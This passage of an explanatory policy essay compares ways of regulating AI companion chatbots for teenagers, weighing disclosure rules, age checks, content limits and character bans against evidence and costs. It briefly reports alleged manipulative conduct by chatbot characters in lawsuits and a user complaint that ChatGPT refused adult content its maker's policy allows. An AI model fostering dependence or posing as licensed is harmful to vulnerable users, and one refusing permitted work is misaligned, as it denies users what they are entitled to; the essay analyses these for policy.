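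Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science studied two chatbot bills at the legislature's request. Its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that legislators regulate design features rather than content, require companies to provide evidence, and review the effects of any law after it passes.

### One character under five rules

Suppose a 15-year-old talks every evening to a fictional prince who says he loves her. Each of the rules would affect the conversation very differently.

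| Rule | What would change |
|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The prince can go on loving her, but the app must say he is an AI, suggest breaks and refer her to help if she mentions suicide |
| OpenAI's rules for teenagers | ChatGPT can't play him as a lover at all |
| The planned British ban | An age check keeps her out if the app counts as a romantic or sexual companion |
| Character.AI's own ban | She can't chat with the prince or any other character |
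| Disney's copyright | Nothing, unless he is a Disney prince |

OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers twice. Under the December 2025 principles described in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and refuse immersive role-play that is sexualised, violent or about self-harm. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should also avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or suggesting that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes the company as saying that the model should also not call itself a friend.

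### Does any of this work?

The evidence is strongest for limits on content, though most of it comes from laboratory tests of methods such as activation capping. Written rules are less certain to work, because a company also has to train the model to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well models follow it, and OpenAI has since added tests for under-18s to its published safety reports. Such tests can show that a model playing a prince stops declaring his love to a teenager, but not whether the teenager is better off.

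Disclosure has a more basic weakness, because people can become attached to something they know is an AI. In Ofcom's survey, half of the adults who had talked to a character felt connected to it, but only 14% sometimes forgot it was an AI, so at least 36% felt connected without ever forgetting. These people would learn nothing new from a reminder. A reminder could still help someone who is losing touch with reality, and it would address the Pennsylvania allegation fairly directly if it also made clear that the character has no medical licence.

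Enforcing age limits requires knowing which users are minors. OpenAI places users in its teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, roughly Character.AI's reported share, and the system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The teenage version would then have 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of its users would be adults, while 10 minors would still get the adult version.

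Limits also have to cover the right products. In 2025, McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British companion users aged 13 to 18. They screened 1,279 teenagers to find these users, so about 79% of those screened had used an AI companion. Among the users, 78% named ChatGPT. Advice was the most common motive, while romance and sex came last at around 5%. A ban on romantic companion apps would therefore miss most of what teenagers do with companions. It could still protect the few who are most at risk, but their number is hard to measure with a survey. About 7% of users were withdrawing into these relationships, though two-thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships.

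Bans on particular characters are the hardest limits to justify as a safety measure. A user can give the same personality another name, and the harms in the lawsuits came from what the characters allegedly said and how the company responded, not from who the characters were. The exception is a character whose identity itself deceives users, such as one presented as a licensed psychiatrist or a living politician.

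### What the limits cost

Content rules restrict fiction little when they forbid enabling harm but allow depicting it, while the rules for teenagers restrict it more. Taken literally, the ban on romantic language would stop a 16-year-old from rehearsing the balcony scene of *Romeo and Juliet* with ChatGPT as Romeo. A ban on violent immersive role-play could also stop a class from questioning ChatGPT, playing a soldier, about the trenches, depending on how the model applies the term "immersive". Teenagers could still write such scenes elsewhere, but they couldn't act them out with ChatGPT.

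Adults also complain about caution. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, objects that ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced erotica for adults. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and a chatbot is an unreliable source on its maker's plans. But the post illustrates how a model that is more cautious than the policy can keep writers from doing something the policy permits.

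Disclosure burdens users much less. A notice outside the story doesn't affect the plot, though one that interrupts a tense scene is a nuisance. Age limits spare adults in principle, but they fully restrict adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers, as well as teenagers who used characters harmlessly. Removing characters reduces pluralism most directly, because a banned perspective becomes unavailable both to people who share it and to students who want to argue against it.

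McStay and the Virginia commission both favour design limits that would restrict how a persona treats the user rather than what the story contains. Under such limits, a persona could play a villain who betrays other characters, but it could not tell a lonely player that nobody else understands him. These limits would also have applied more directly to the alleged conduct in the Character.AI cases than a ban on sexual content.

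Design limits still have to define which kinds of closeness are harmful. A tutor who remembers a pupil's bad week and asks about it the next Monday is using memory and warmth, which also make a companion chatbot hard to leave. If "intimate functionality" covers both, the British rule would limit romantic role-play with children but also make chatbots worse at teaching and comforting them.
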